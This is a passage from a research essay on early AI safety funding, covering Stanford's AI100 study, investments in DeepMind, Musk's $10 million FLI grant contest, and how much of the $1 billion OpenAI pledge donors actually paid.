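times its annual spending. A study that cost $50,000 a year would need about $1.2 million, and one that cost $200,000 a year would need $4.9 million. Both costs are invented, and the real one could lie outside that range.

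The study's aims were also much broader than those of MIRI or CSER. A standing committee of seven, led by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, was to recruit a panel every five years to report on AI's development and its effects on society. Horvitz's memo lists 18 topics, including privacy, democracy, law, warfare and crime. Several are about how to get more benefit from AI. He thought people were already dying because fields such as healthcare were slow to adopt AI, and that the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about AI.

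Loss of control is on the list, and Horvitz asked what research might make it less likely. But he wrote that anxieties need to be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and suggested that studies might reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes couldn't happen. Under another topic, he asked whether premature fear of machines could slow or stop useful research. CSER's founders started from the view that human technology might threaten humanity's survival, whereas Horvitz wanted the study to find out, among other things, whether AI could do so.

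Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, counted two of the 18 topics as being about the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but he had not heard how soon the programme would fund research on it. The first panel did not take up the problem. Its September 2016 report dismissed superhuman robots as nowhere in sight and probably impossible, and its chairman, Peter Stone, said the panel had made a conscious decision not to give the idea credence. Stanford has not published the size of the gift, but only a small part of it could reasonably count as money for AI safety.

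### Why the donors are hard to trace

Donors to universities often make restricted gifts, which the university may spend only on an agreed purpose. These gifts are still hard to trace, because outsiders rarely see the agreement between the donor and the university, and the pooled accounts of Oxford and Cambridge don't show its terms.

Martin's gift to Oxford was famous, but the money is hard to trace because it reached FHI through grants from the school that the gift created. FHI would record the school as its funder, while a list of Martin's gifts would show more than £70 million for Oxford. The £2.5 million that FHI received from the school is less than 4 per cent of that, and some of it wasn't Martin's if the school had other donors by the time of the second grant.

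Retrospective accounts by insiders fill some of these gaps but may still omit donors' names. Sandberg gives FHI's private donations to the nearest £10,000 but names none of the individual donors.

Universities can also be slow to release a gift. Sandberg recalls that FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account within the philosophy faculty, even though the funder and the university had already approved it.

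## Buying shares in AI companies

Some donors to MIRI, FHI or CSER also bought shares in companies that were trying to build advanced AI. Unlike donations, shares could earn them a profit, but Musk said he invested mainly to keep watch on the technology. The best-documented case is DeepMind, a London company in which Thiel's venture capital firm, Tallinn and Musk all held stakes before Google bought it in January 2014.

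Owning shares in an AI company can give an investor influence over it. Early investors talk to the founders and learn what they are building and how fast. A large investor can ask for a seat on the board, which votes on major decisions, while a small one may become an adviser without a vote. If someone offers to buy the company, shareholders can press for conditions or look for a different buyer. Once they have sold, they depend on whatever promises the buyer made.

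### Who owned DeepMind

DeepMind found its first major investor, Thiel, through the Singularity Institute. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. This account comes from Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

DeepMind raised £2 million in February 2011, £15 million the following winter and £25 million in 2013, according to *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post that reconstructs the company's share register. The total of £42 million was about $67 million, roughly ten times what donors gave MIRI from 2010 to 2015.

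Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind at the start. In a correction quoted in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn says that his investment fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He was already matching gifts to the Singularity Institute in December 2010, about a year before DeepMind's second round, so the dates don't fit Kahn's claim that investing in DeepMind first made him worry about AI.

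Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. Hassabis told him that AI belonged on his list of threats to humanity, and Musk soon invested $5 million in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, "as a way to monitor what it was doing" (Isaacson, 2023, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*).

The share counts below come from DeepMind's annual return at Companies House, the British company register, as reported in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The last two columns multiply each holder's percentage by a low and a high reported sale price. They do not account for share options or any special rights attached to particular shares.

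| Holder | Shares | Percentage | Value at $500 million | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $137 million | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $105 million | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $26 million | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $22 million | $29 million |
| Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $15 million | $20 million |
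| Everyone else, including Tallinn's fund | 6,371,137 | 38.8% | $194 million | $252 million |

Pulse says that Founders Fund owned more than all three founders, which is true only of each founder separately, since together they held 30.7 per cent. The fund's stake was not all Thiel's own, because a venture capital fund also invests other people's money.

### The price and the profit

Reports of the sale price differ by more than $100 million. Fortune (2023) puts it at $500 million and Pulse at around $600 million. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* gives $650 million, and *Two great recent startup stories* gives £400 million, which was about $660 million at the January 2014 exchange rate of about $1.65 to the pound.

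The Spectator also says that Hassabis made $136 million, exactly the value of his shares at a total price of $650 million. Someone may have calculated that figure from the same register, so it may not be independent confirmation.

If Musk put in only $5 million, he paid about $10 a share. Each share was worth between $30 and $40 at the sale, so he would have got back three to four times his money. Tallinn's 1 per cent would have brought in $5 million to $6.5 million, but it is not known how much his fund paid.

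Founders Fund probably did better than Musk. According to the LessWrong post *Book review*, also about Mallaby's book, Thiel had decided against further investment by late 2012. If so, the fund invested at most the £17 million (about $27 million) that DeepMind raised in its first two rounds. It got back at least five times what it invested, and probably much more, since other investors had supplied part of the £17 million.

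### What influence the investors had

Musk's stake in DeepMind gave him access to Hassabis, and within weeks of their conversation about AI, Musk was describing the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk wanted to keep an eye on DeepMind, and Google was the buyer he trusted least, but *Book review* suggests that his boasting about the investment may have helped prompt Google to buy the company.

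Founders Fund is the only investment firm known to have had a seat on DeepMind's board. Luke Nosek, a partner at the fund and a friend of Musk's, held the seat. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always had a board majority, so Nosek could try to persuade them but could not outvote them. A shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can normally block a special resolution at a British company, such as a change to its constitution. Whether Founders Fund could have used its shares to block a sale would depend on DeepMind's articles and shareholder agreements.

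Thiel's only recorded demand, that DeepMind move to Silicon Valley, was unrelated to safety. Hassabis persuaded him to invest without the move.

Tallinn seems to have had a larger role than a 1 per cent stake would normally bring. His Leverhulme profile lists him as a former director, although other accounts describe him only as an adviser. The founders may have valued his experience at Skype, or his interest in the risks, more than his money.

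At the end of 2013, when Google was about to buy DeepMind, two DeepMind investors, Nosek and Musk, tried to persuade Hassabis to sell to one of Musk's companies instead. *拒絕特斯拉和SpaceX收購 他打臉馬斯克*, a Chinese-language extract from Mallaby's book, describes the attempt. Nosek told Musk about the Google deal at a party in Los Angeles, and the two men shut themselves in a closet with Musk's wife, Talulah Riley, and called Hassabis on Skype. They first suggested Tesla as the buyer. Hassabis replied that Tesla, which was still losing money in most quarters, didn't have the cash to support the research. They then proposed SpaceX. Hassabis said that it had nothing to do with AI and lacked the computing power, and Musk's suggestion of using AI in robots on Mars didn't persuade him.

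Nosek later admitted that neither Founders Fund nor Musk could have paid for what DeepMind needed. He was probably right. In 2015, its second year under Google, DeepMind spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs alone, more than investors had put in during all its years as an independent company. Thiel's decision to stop investing had also removed the most obvious source of new money, and shareholders who couldn't fund the next few years had little to offer the founders as they chose a buyer.

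Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, according to *Book review*, but Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis's preferences and Google's computing power appear to have mattered more than what the outside shareholders wanted.

### The promised ethics board

DeepMind's leaders wanted a board to oversee ethics and safety after the sale, and Suleyman pressed Google hardest for it. So the deal's best-known safety condition seems to have come from the founders. None of these accounts shows Founders Fund, Tallinn or Musk making such a board a condition of their investments.

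Isaacson calls the body a "safety council" and says that Page agreed to create it with Musk as a member. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended its only meeting, at SpaceX. Musk decided that the council was worthless.

Hassabis saw the meeting differently. Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, writes that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him" by helping to start OpenAI. Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, and he testified in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Page was indifferent to human extinction, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Quite possibly, the council had no real power and two of its guests also took advantage of it.

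A single meeting is weak evidence of oversight, and neither account mentions any change the council made at DeepMind. Musk had sold his shares by then, so he was there because Page had agreed to have him.

### Musk and Vicarious

In March 2014, two months after the DeepMind sale, Musk joined a $40 million funding round for Vicarious, a Californian company trying to build AI modelled on the human brain. Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher invested too. Musk told CNBC that June that he had put money into DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, because he thought it might be dangerous, and not for the return.

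Musk stated his motive clearly, but his share of Vicarious's $40 million round is not public, and nothing suggests that the investment obliged the company to do any safety work. Even if his motive were enough to make the investment safety funding, it would be wrong to count the whole round as his money.

### Whether a shareholding counts as safety funding

The case for counting these investments as safety funding rests mostly on the investors' motives, and Musk's behaviour gives some support to what he said about his. He and Nosek spent an hour in a closet trying to talk Hassabis out of a sale that was about to triple or quadruple Musk's money and bring Nosek's fund well over $100 million. Investors who cared only about profit are unlikely to have tried to stop the sale.

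Musk, at least, may have wanted control of DeepMind as much as safety, since he ran both of the companies he proposed as buyers. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's harsh judgement that a year later Musk was still bitter and, if he couldn't build AI himself, "wanted nobody to do so".

One could also argue that the money backed unusually careful people. Mallaby told the magazine Persuasion that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety. If somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it might be safer for founders like these to build it first. This argument also assumes that less careful people would otherwise have led the field and that the founders would keep enough control to act on their concerns. The sale to Google makes the second assumption doubtful.

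The argument from motive also doesn't apply to all the investors. According to *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because almost nobody else would, and he stopped once it became too expensive and too mainstream. These are ordinary reasons for a venture capitalist. Founders Fund had by far the largest stake of the three, so most of their combined investment has no documented safety motive.

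The objections to counting the money as safety funding are stronger. The investors are not known to have required DeepMind to spend any of it on safety, and the company's purpose was to "solve intelligence". Their money paid for AI development, which many people worried about AI wanted to slow down. Persuasion's interviewer remarked that people who set out to make AI safe keep ending up at the forefront of building it, and Mallaby agreed.

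Profits also make the sums hard to add up. Leaving tax aside, a $5 million donation to MIRI leaves the donor $5 million poorer, whereas Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind and got back $15 million to $20 million, a profit of $10 million to $15 million. A total that includes his investment should arguably subtract the proceeds, but his contribution would then be negative, which makes little sense. Ignoring the proceeds, however, would count a very profitable investment as money given away.

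A fairer method would count only what an investor gave up for the sake of safety. If an investor had accepted a lower price for his shares so that Google would guarantee an independent safety board, it would be reasonable to add the difference to his gifts. Facebook's higher offer isn't an example of this, because Hassabis chose Google for other reasons, and the size of the difference isn't known.

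By 2018 Tallinn was supporting nonprofits almost exclusively, arguing that an organisation trying to both do good and make a profit has to trade one against the other.

For these reasons, the DeepMind and Vicarious investments do not belong in a total for AI safety. They are worth recording separately, as money that gave the investors access and might have given them influence. Including them would greatly increase any total, since Musk's $5 million alone equals about three-quarters of all the contributions MIRI received from 2010 to 2015.

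Money given to a company for safety work can still count as safety funding. Tallinn's investment company owned just under 9 per cent of Faculty, a London AI business. Kahn reports that Tallinn also gave Faculty cryptocurrency in 2018 and 2020, worth about $750,000 at the time, which helped it hire AI safety experts. Only the gift would count as safety funding, even though a successful safety programme might have made his shares more valuable.

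## Musk's $10 million and the Future of Life Institute's grant contest

On 15 January 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for a worldwide AI safety research programme. This was about 50% more than donors gave MIRI in the six years from 2010 to 2015. FLI was less than a year old. In 2014 it had received $201,329 and spent $22,410, according to ProPublica, and it paid none of its directors.

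Musk made the promise after the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter calling for such research. He said he was "today committing $10M", in a statement the institute quoted when it named the winners. A week after the announcement, Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, wrote that Musk had "decided to donate" the money and called it a pledge, so only the headline suggests that he had already paid.

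### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for proposals on 22 January. It offered about $6 million and kept the other $4 million for later contests. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, lasting up to three years, and centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for new research centres on AI policy. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education.

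FLI wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone. It told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds basic research. The work had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. Eligible topics ranged from proving that software meets its specification to asking how a society with few jobs could flourish. Universities could keep at most 15 per cent of a grant for overheads such as buildings and administration.

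The contest had two rounds. Applicants first submitted a short summary, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel assembled by FLI screened these and invited the most promising applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. A panel of scientists then ranked them and could adjust their budgets. FLI counted 16 reviewers in all.

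Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. FLI chose 37 of them and awarded roughly 7 per cent of the money requested.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the winners on 1 July under the headline *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The $11 million combined Musk's whole pledge with a new contribution from Open Philanthropy, although FLI planned to award only about $7 million. Fortune (2015) reported that day that the 37 groups had already received a share of the $7 million, but according to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the payments were not due until 1 September.

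### Who won

The winners were 32 research projects, one centre, and four conferences or educational programmes. The amounts below come from the list in FLI's 2015 annual report.

| Recipient | Work | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
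| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI human values through human-like concepts | $20,000 |

Russell received the largest project grant and Sotala the smallest. The median was about $130,000. Ten projects received less than $100,000, the bottom of the range in the call, and three received more than $250,000.

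FLI encouraged small budgets. Before the final round, it emailed applicants that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a higher rate still for $100,000 projects. This spread the money over more teams but gave researchers with expensive projects less reason to apply. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who considered withdrawing but stayed in. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason, and that it also helped explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI.

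The Oxford–Cambridge centre received $1.5 million, which was the maximum for a centre and more than a fifth of all the money awarded. Private donors had given FHI only slightly more in its entire first decade, at most about $1.6 million. Applicants for a centre grant had to address questions such as whether anyone could verify that developers were obeying a policy, and whether the policy would hold back useful technology.

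MIRI's $250,000 equalled about two months of its spending at the 2015 rate. Even with the smaller grant for AI Impacts, MIRI received less than 5 per cent of the money awarded, although it was the organisation that had worked on the problem longest. Most of Musk's money went to university researchers, many of whom had never received a grant for AI safety because nobody had offered one.

Some of the work was only loosely about advanced AI. Four grants, together worth $482,236, funded work on autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, jobs, and threats to the financial system. They make up 7 per cent of the money awarded. It seems reasonable to include them in the total because the funders did and they hardly change it.

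FLI says it awarded $7.1 million in total, but the 37 amounts on its list add up to $6,704,830. The list shows sums recommended for funding, so FLI may have raised some budgets later or included fees in the larger figure. The lower figure is the better estimate of what researchers could expect to receive.

### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after Musk's announcement. It followed FLI's contest closely because it regarded the grants as the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It feared that good researchers who applied and got nothing might lose interest in the subject.

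GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how GiveWell judged the proposals. Howie Lempel, the programme officer in charge, read the first-round applications with Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. They concluded that with only $6 million available, FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff asked applicants and AI researchers how they thought the contest was going, and attended the panel's final meeting in late June, where they concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the extra money. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

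The terms of Musk's gift gave Open Philanthropy another reason to add money. FLI had to spread the $6 million evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, and it was choosing all the winners at once, so it could not use the full amount if it chose any shorter projects. If it had split the first year's $2 million equally between one-year and three-year projects, it would have paid out only $1 million in each of the next two years. It could then have awarded only $4 million in total, even if good proposals remained unfunded. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Lempel also helped rework budgets so that more projects could run for three years. He and Dewey thought that without this, about ten projects would have lost some of their value.

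About eight of the 37 winners were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Eight projects at the contest's average of about $149,000 would cost $1.19 million, which fits the size of its gift. FLI might have funded some of the eight by cutting other grants, so fewer than eight may have owed their funding to Open Philanthropy. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

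In the first round, Amodei argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed without his support. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

This appears to be the first large AI safety grant from Moskovitz and Tuna's money. It was almost as much as MIRI received from all donors in 2014, and it came five months after Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority. Open Philanthropy provided less than a fifth of the contest's money, and it also got an early look at the whole range of proposals, a seat for Amodei on the review panel, and some influence over how FLI spent Musk's $6 million. Dewey, who helped run the contest while he was at FHI, later joined Open Philanthropy to manage its AI grants.

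Open Philanthropy had reservations, mostly because FLI was both asking it for money and telling it how good the proposals were. It thought the first-round applications were strong overall, but found far fewer outstanding ones than FLI's poll of reviewers had implied.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to the applicants. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until that year, was now an analyst at GiveWell. His successor at MIRI, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Another analyst, Nick Beckstead, helped to decide on the grant while he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. These ties do not show that the panel made bad choices. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety, but the people who made that judgement were close to some of the applicants.

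### How much of the $10 million arrived

At least some of the grant money went through the donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation does not have to publicly name donors to such a fund, and the date and size of any deposit by Musk are unknown.

FLI's own records are the next best evidence. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars. The first two columns come from FLI's Forms 990 and the third from its annual reports. The last column is FLI's total spending multiplied by the percentage it reported for research grants.

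| Year | Contributions received | Expenses | Spending reported by FLI | Research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2016 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The two spending figures for 2015 differ by $1.2 million, probably because the community foundation paid some of the winners directly. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) and *2017 Annual Report* (2018) give totals close to those on its tax returns, so by then the research payments were probably passing through FLI's own accounts.

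FLI did not receive the full $10 million in 2015, when it took in only $2.1 million from all donors. Its net assets were never above about $1.5 million at the end of any year from 2015 to 2018. Even if Musk had been its only donor, FLI would have received less than $10 million from him by the end of 2017. The rest could have been in the donor-advised fund, or Musk might not have paid it yet.

Musk paid a good part of the $10 million. FLI reported about $6 million of research grants from 2015 to 2017. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million, and in 2015 it described Musk as the only other source of money for the contest. The remaining $4.8 million or so almost certainly came from him. This estimate depends on rounded percentages and on FLI's own reports, so it could be off by a few hundred thousand dollars.

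The Musk Foundation's tax filings do not settle the matter. Coren (2020), in *All the causes Elon Musk’s foundation has donated money to since 2002*, found that the foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015. That is about $6.9 million over 14 years, too little to include a $10 million payment to FLI in 2015. In 2016 Musk gave the foundation 1.2 million Tesla shares, and it began to make much larger grants. The biggest were $10 million to YC.org, a research group set up by startup investor Y Combinator, and $50 million to two donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity.

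The $10 million gift to YC.org is separate from the FLI pledge of the same amount. Together, the three recipients accounted for 86 per cent of the foundation's reported giving, so the total was about $70 million. All its other grants since 2002 therefore came to roughly $10 million, spread over about 200 nonprofits, and the median grant was $10,000. The foundation could have paid FLI an instalment or two, but it is very unlikely to have paid the entire pledge.

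Musk could have given the money personally, and individuals do not file public lists of their gifts. The Vanguard and Fidelity funds could also have passed some of it to FLI without naming him. But money the foundation gave those funds in later years could not have been the source of the first payments in 2015.

FLI's later tax returns allow a more favourable reading, that Musk gave the full $10 million in five annual payments of $2 million. FLI's contributions were above $2 million in every year from 2015 to 2019, then fell below $500,000 in 2020. This is suggestive, but other donors also gave substantial amounts. In 2017 alone, four donors gave FLI at least $100,000 each. If Open Philanthropy's grant arrived in 2015, it would account for more than half of FLI's contributions that year, and most of Musk's first $2 million must have gone elsewhere, probably to the donor-advised fund.

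In 2015 FLI spent only about $320,000 on anything besides research grants, and just four donors gave it $5,000 or more. In March 2016 Good Ventures recorded a further $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for FLI's general costs. FLI's tax returns show no pay for its officers until 2021, which let it pass on nearly everything it raised for the grants. Open Philanthropy liked the low costs but considered it somewhat risky to rely on volunteers.

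### The $4 million left for later

FLI opened a second contest in December 2017, this time for research on artificial general intelligence. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* describes it as the second round of the programme announced in January 2015. FLI chose ten projects to share $2 million. The money came from Musk, according to *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018).

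The $2 million was therefore probably part of the original pledge, though it could have been a new gift to the same programme. With the $6 million set aside in 2015, the two contests account for at most $8 million of the $10 million. The remaining $2 million may have paid for FLI's other work, stayed in a fund for years, or never arrived. This evidence does not show whether the pledge was paid in full.

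### From payment to research

The grants that FLI announced in July 2015 were meant to support work until August 2018. Most winners had multi-year projects, but FLI issued them a series of one-year grants because of how it received its own funding. Each year a committee was to read each team's progress report and could cut, increase or end that team's grant. Some winners told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan research and hire people.

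Sebastian Farquhar, who wrote the AI Impacts estimate, allowed for delays at universities by assuming that the winners spent none of their grants in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and 32 per cent later. On that schedule, the winners would have spent about $2.5 million of the $6.7 million on FLI's list by the end of 2016 and about $4.6 million by the end of 2017.

| By the end of | Awarded | Paid out | Spent by winners on Farquhar's assumption |
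|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 2016 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 2017 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

At the end of 2016, nearly two years after Musk's announcement, researchers had used perhaps a quarter of the $10 million. Farquhar based the schedule on overall figures and warned that it would be wrong for individual grants. One example is AI Impacts, a small project outside a university. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) planned to spend the project's $49,310 over a year from September 2015, mostly on a part-time researcher. If she spent it evenly, about $16,000 went on research before the end of 2015. That is too little to affect the total, but it shows that much of the delay came from the universities.

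FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grant winners by the end of 2016 and another 33 academic papers in 2017. One of the first, by Armstrong at FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, was about how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to take the interruptions into account. FLI's list for 2016 also includes MIRI's well-received paper on reasoning under uncertainty. Paper counts don't show how much of this work depended on the grants, since MIRI and FHI had other money and would have kept doing research without them.

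Open Philanthropy assessed the funded projects in 2017, with low confidence because it had not examined them in depth. Dewey thought four of them were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed good enough for Open Philanthropy to fund directly and unlikely to have happened without the contest. It was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, which it probably would not have funded. Eight grants went to effective altruists who would quite likely have done similar work without the contest.

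Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety to win a grant. The Future of Life Institute had anticipated this. *An International Request for Proposals*, its page of answers for applicants, called the practice "fishing for money" and said the institute would reject such proposals. That rule is hard to enforce when the call covers any work that makes AI more robust. The small grants may have made the problem worse. Open Philanthropy noticed that many three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor with that much money could more easily add a safety question to existing work than start a new line of research.

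The contest may also have influenced public funding. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant contest also played a role.

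## The $1 billion pledge to OpenAI and what was paid

OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015 and said its funders had committed $1 billion, the largest pledge anyone had yet made for AI meant to benefit humanity. By the end of 2021, donors had paid the nonprofit $133.2 million, about 13 per cent of the pledge, including roughly $38 million from Musk. No payments are known to have been made before 2016.

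OpenAI named nine funders. Six were people: Altman, Musk, Hoffman, Thiel, the investor Jessica Livingston and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The others were Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI gave one total for all nine, without individual amounts or payment dates, so outsiders could not tell how much each funder owed or whether any payment was late. OpenAI also said it would spend very little of the money in the next few years.

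### How $100 million became $1 billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In an email from late 2015, which OpenAI (2024) released during its legal fight with him, Musk told them that this would sound "hopeless" and that "we should say that we are starting with a $1B funding commitment". He was comparing the sum with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" (Fortune, 2024).

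The $1 billion figure was partly a recruiting tool. The same email discussed what to offer new staff, and on 8 December Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. A researcher thinking of leaving Google would want to know that OpenAI could keep paying a competitive salary. In 2016 OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million and the researcher Ian Goodfellow $808,243, according to ProPublica.

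Musk's promise to make up the difference is harder to interpret. He called it real, but he gave no timetable, and the amount depended on what everyone else gave. If the others had given the $100 million in the original plan, his share would have been $900 million. He may not have expected to pay anywhere near that much. In July 2017 he was still looking for other donors, and told Brockman he was going to Sun Valley, Idaho, to ask for a donation, according to messages in a second post by OpenAI (2024).

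Some later accounts wrongly credit Musk with the entire publicly announced pledge, though his private email gives the claim some basis. He testified in 2026 that he had spoken of giving up to $1 billion, a sum he would have owed only if nobody else had given anything. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him at the trial on whether he had backed off his commitment. Musk became visibly irritated and called some of the questions "unfair" and "misleading", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

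Musk fell far short of the literal terms of the email. Other donors gave about $95 million by the end of 2021, so covering the rest would have cost him about $905 million. He paid 4 per cent of that. But OpenAI never spent close to $1 billion as a nonprofit, and without a timetable it is hard to say when he broke his promise.

### What reached OpenAI

The nonprofit's tax returns give the following figures, in millions of dollars.

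| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 |
| Total | 133.2 | 109.2 | |

Expenses fell in 2019 because OpenAI moved its staff to a new for-profit subsidiary, so the later figures no longer describe the whole laboratory.

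Contributions in 2021 came to only $3,066, so the total is $133.2 million through either 2020 or 2021. OpenAI (2025) gave the same figure in a motion asking the court to reject Musk's claims before trial. A further $5 million in 2023 brings the total through 2024 to $138.2 million, less than 14 per cent of the pledge. Altman and Brockman's original figure of $100 million was much closer to what donors gave.

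The returns also suggest that OpenAI did not regard the $1 billion as money it was owed. Under accrual accounting, a binding promise of that size could have made the figure in its first return far larger than the $13.8 million it reported. Either OpenAI counted only the cash, or the funders' promises were not firm enough to record.

### Musk's payments

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had funded into a business. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial. In her ruling, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she treated it as undisputed that Musk had donated approximately $38 million. That is nearly four times what he had pledged to FLI.

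The $38 million includes rent. Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020. The rest came in quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017:

$38.0 million − $12.7 million = $25.3 million

That is about five quarterly gifts. OpenAI says these gifts ended in August 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit version of the lab. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020. Just under $10 million, about a quarter of his total, came after he left.

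OpenAI and Musk explain the halt differently. OpenAI says that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he withheld funding during the talks. Musk suspected that the others wanted to use his donations to build a private company. On 20 September 2017 he told them to leave or commit to the nonprofit, and complained of being "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

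Brockman's private notes give Musk's suspicion some support. That November, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. But according to OpenAI's dates, Musk had already stopped his quarterly gifts by then, so nothing Altman or Brockman told him that autumn can explain why he stopped.

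At first, OpenAI did not have the tax status that lets American donors deduct their gifts, so it told Musk to give to YC.org, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts gifts for a new project and passes them on. Once OpenAI had that status itself, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

These three recipients dominated Coren's count of the Musk Foundation's giving. They received $60 million, but at least $22 million of it must have gone somewhere other than OpenAI or stayed in the funds, so counting the full amount as money for OpenAI would overstate Musk's gifts by more than half. An instalment from Musk could also be counted twice, once under his name and again under YC's, because YC Research, apparently the same organisation as YC.org, was one of the nine funders in the pledge.

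OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI because the money belonged to YC.org, Vanguard and Fidelity as soon as he handed it over, which made them the donors. The organisations did legally own the money. But neither side could identify an instance of one of them failing to pass it on as Musk directed, and the judge ruled that using an intermediary did not remove his right to sue. In an account of who funded OpenAI, it would be misleading to credit the intermediaries instead of Musk.

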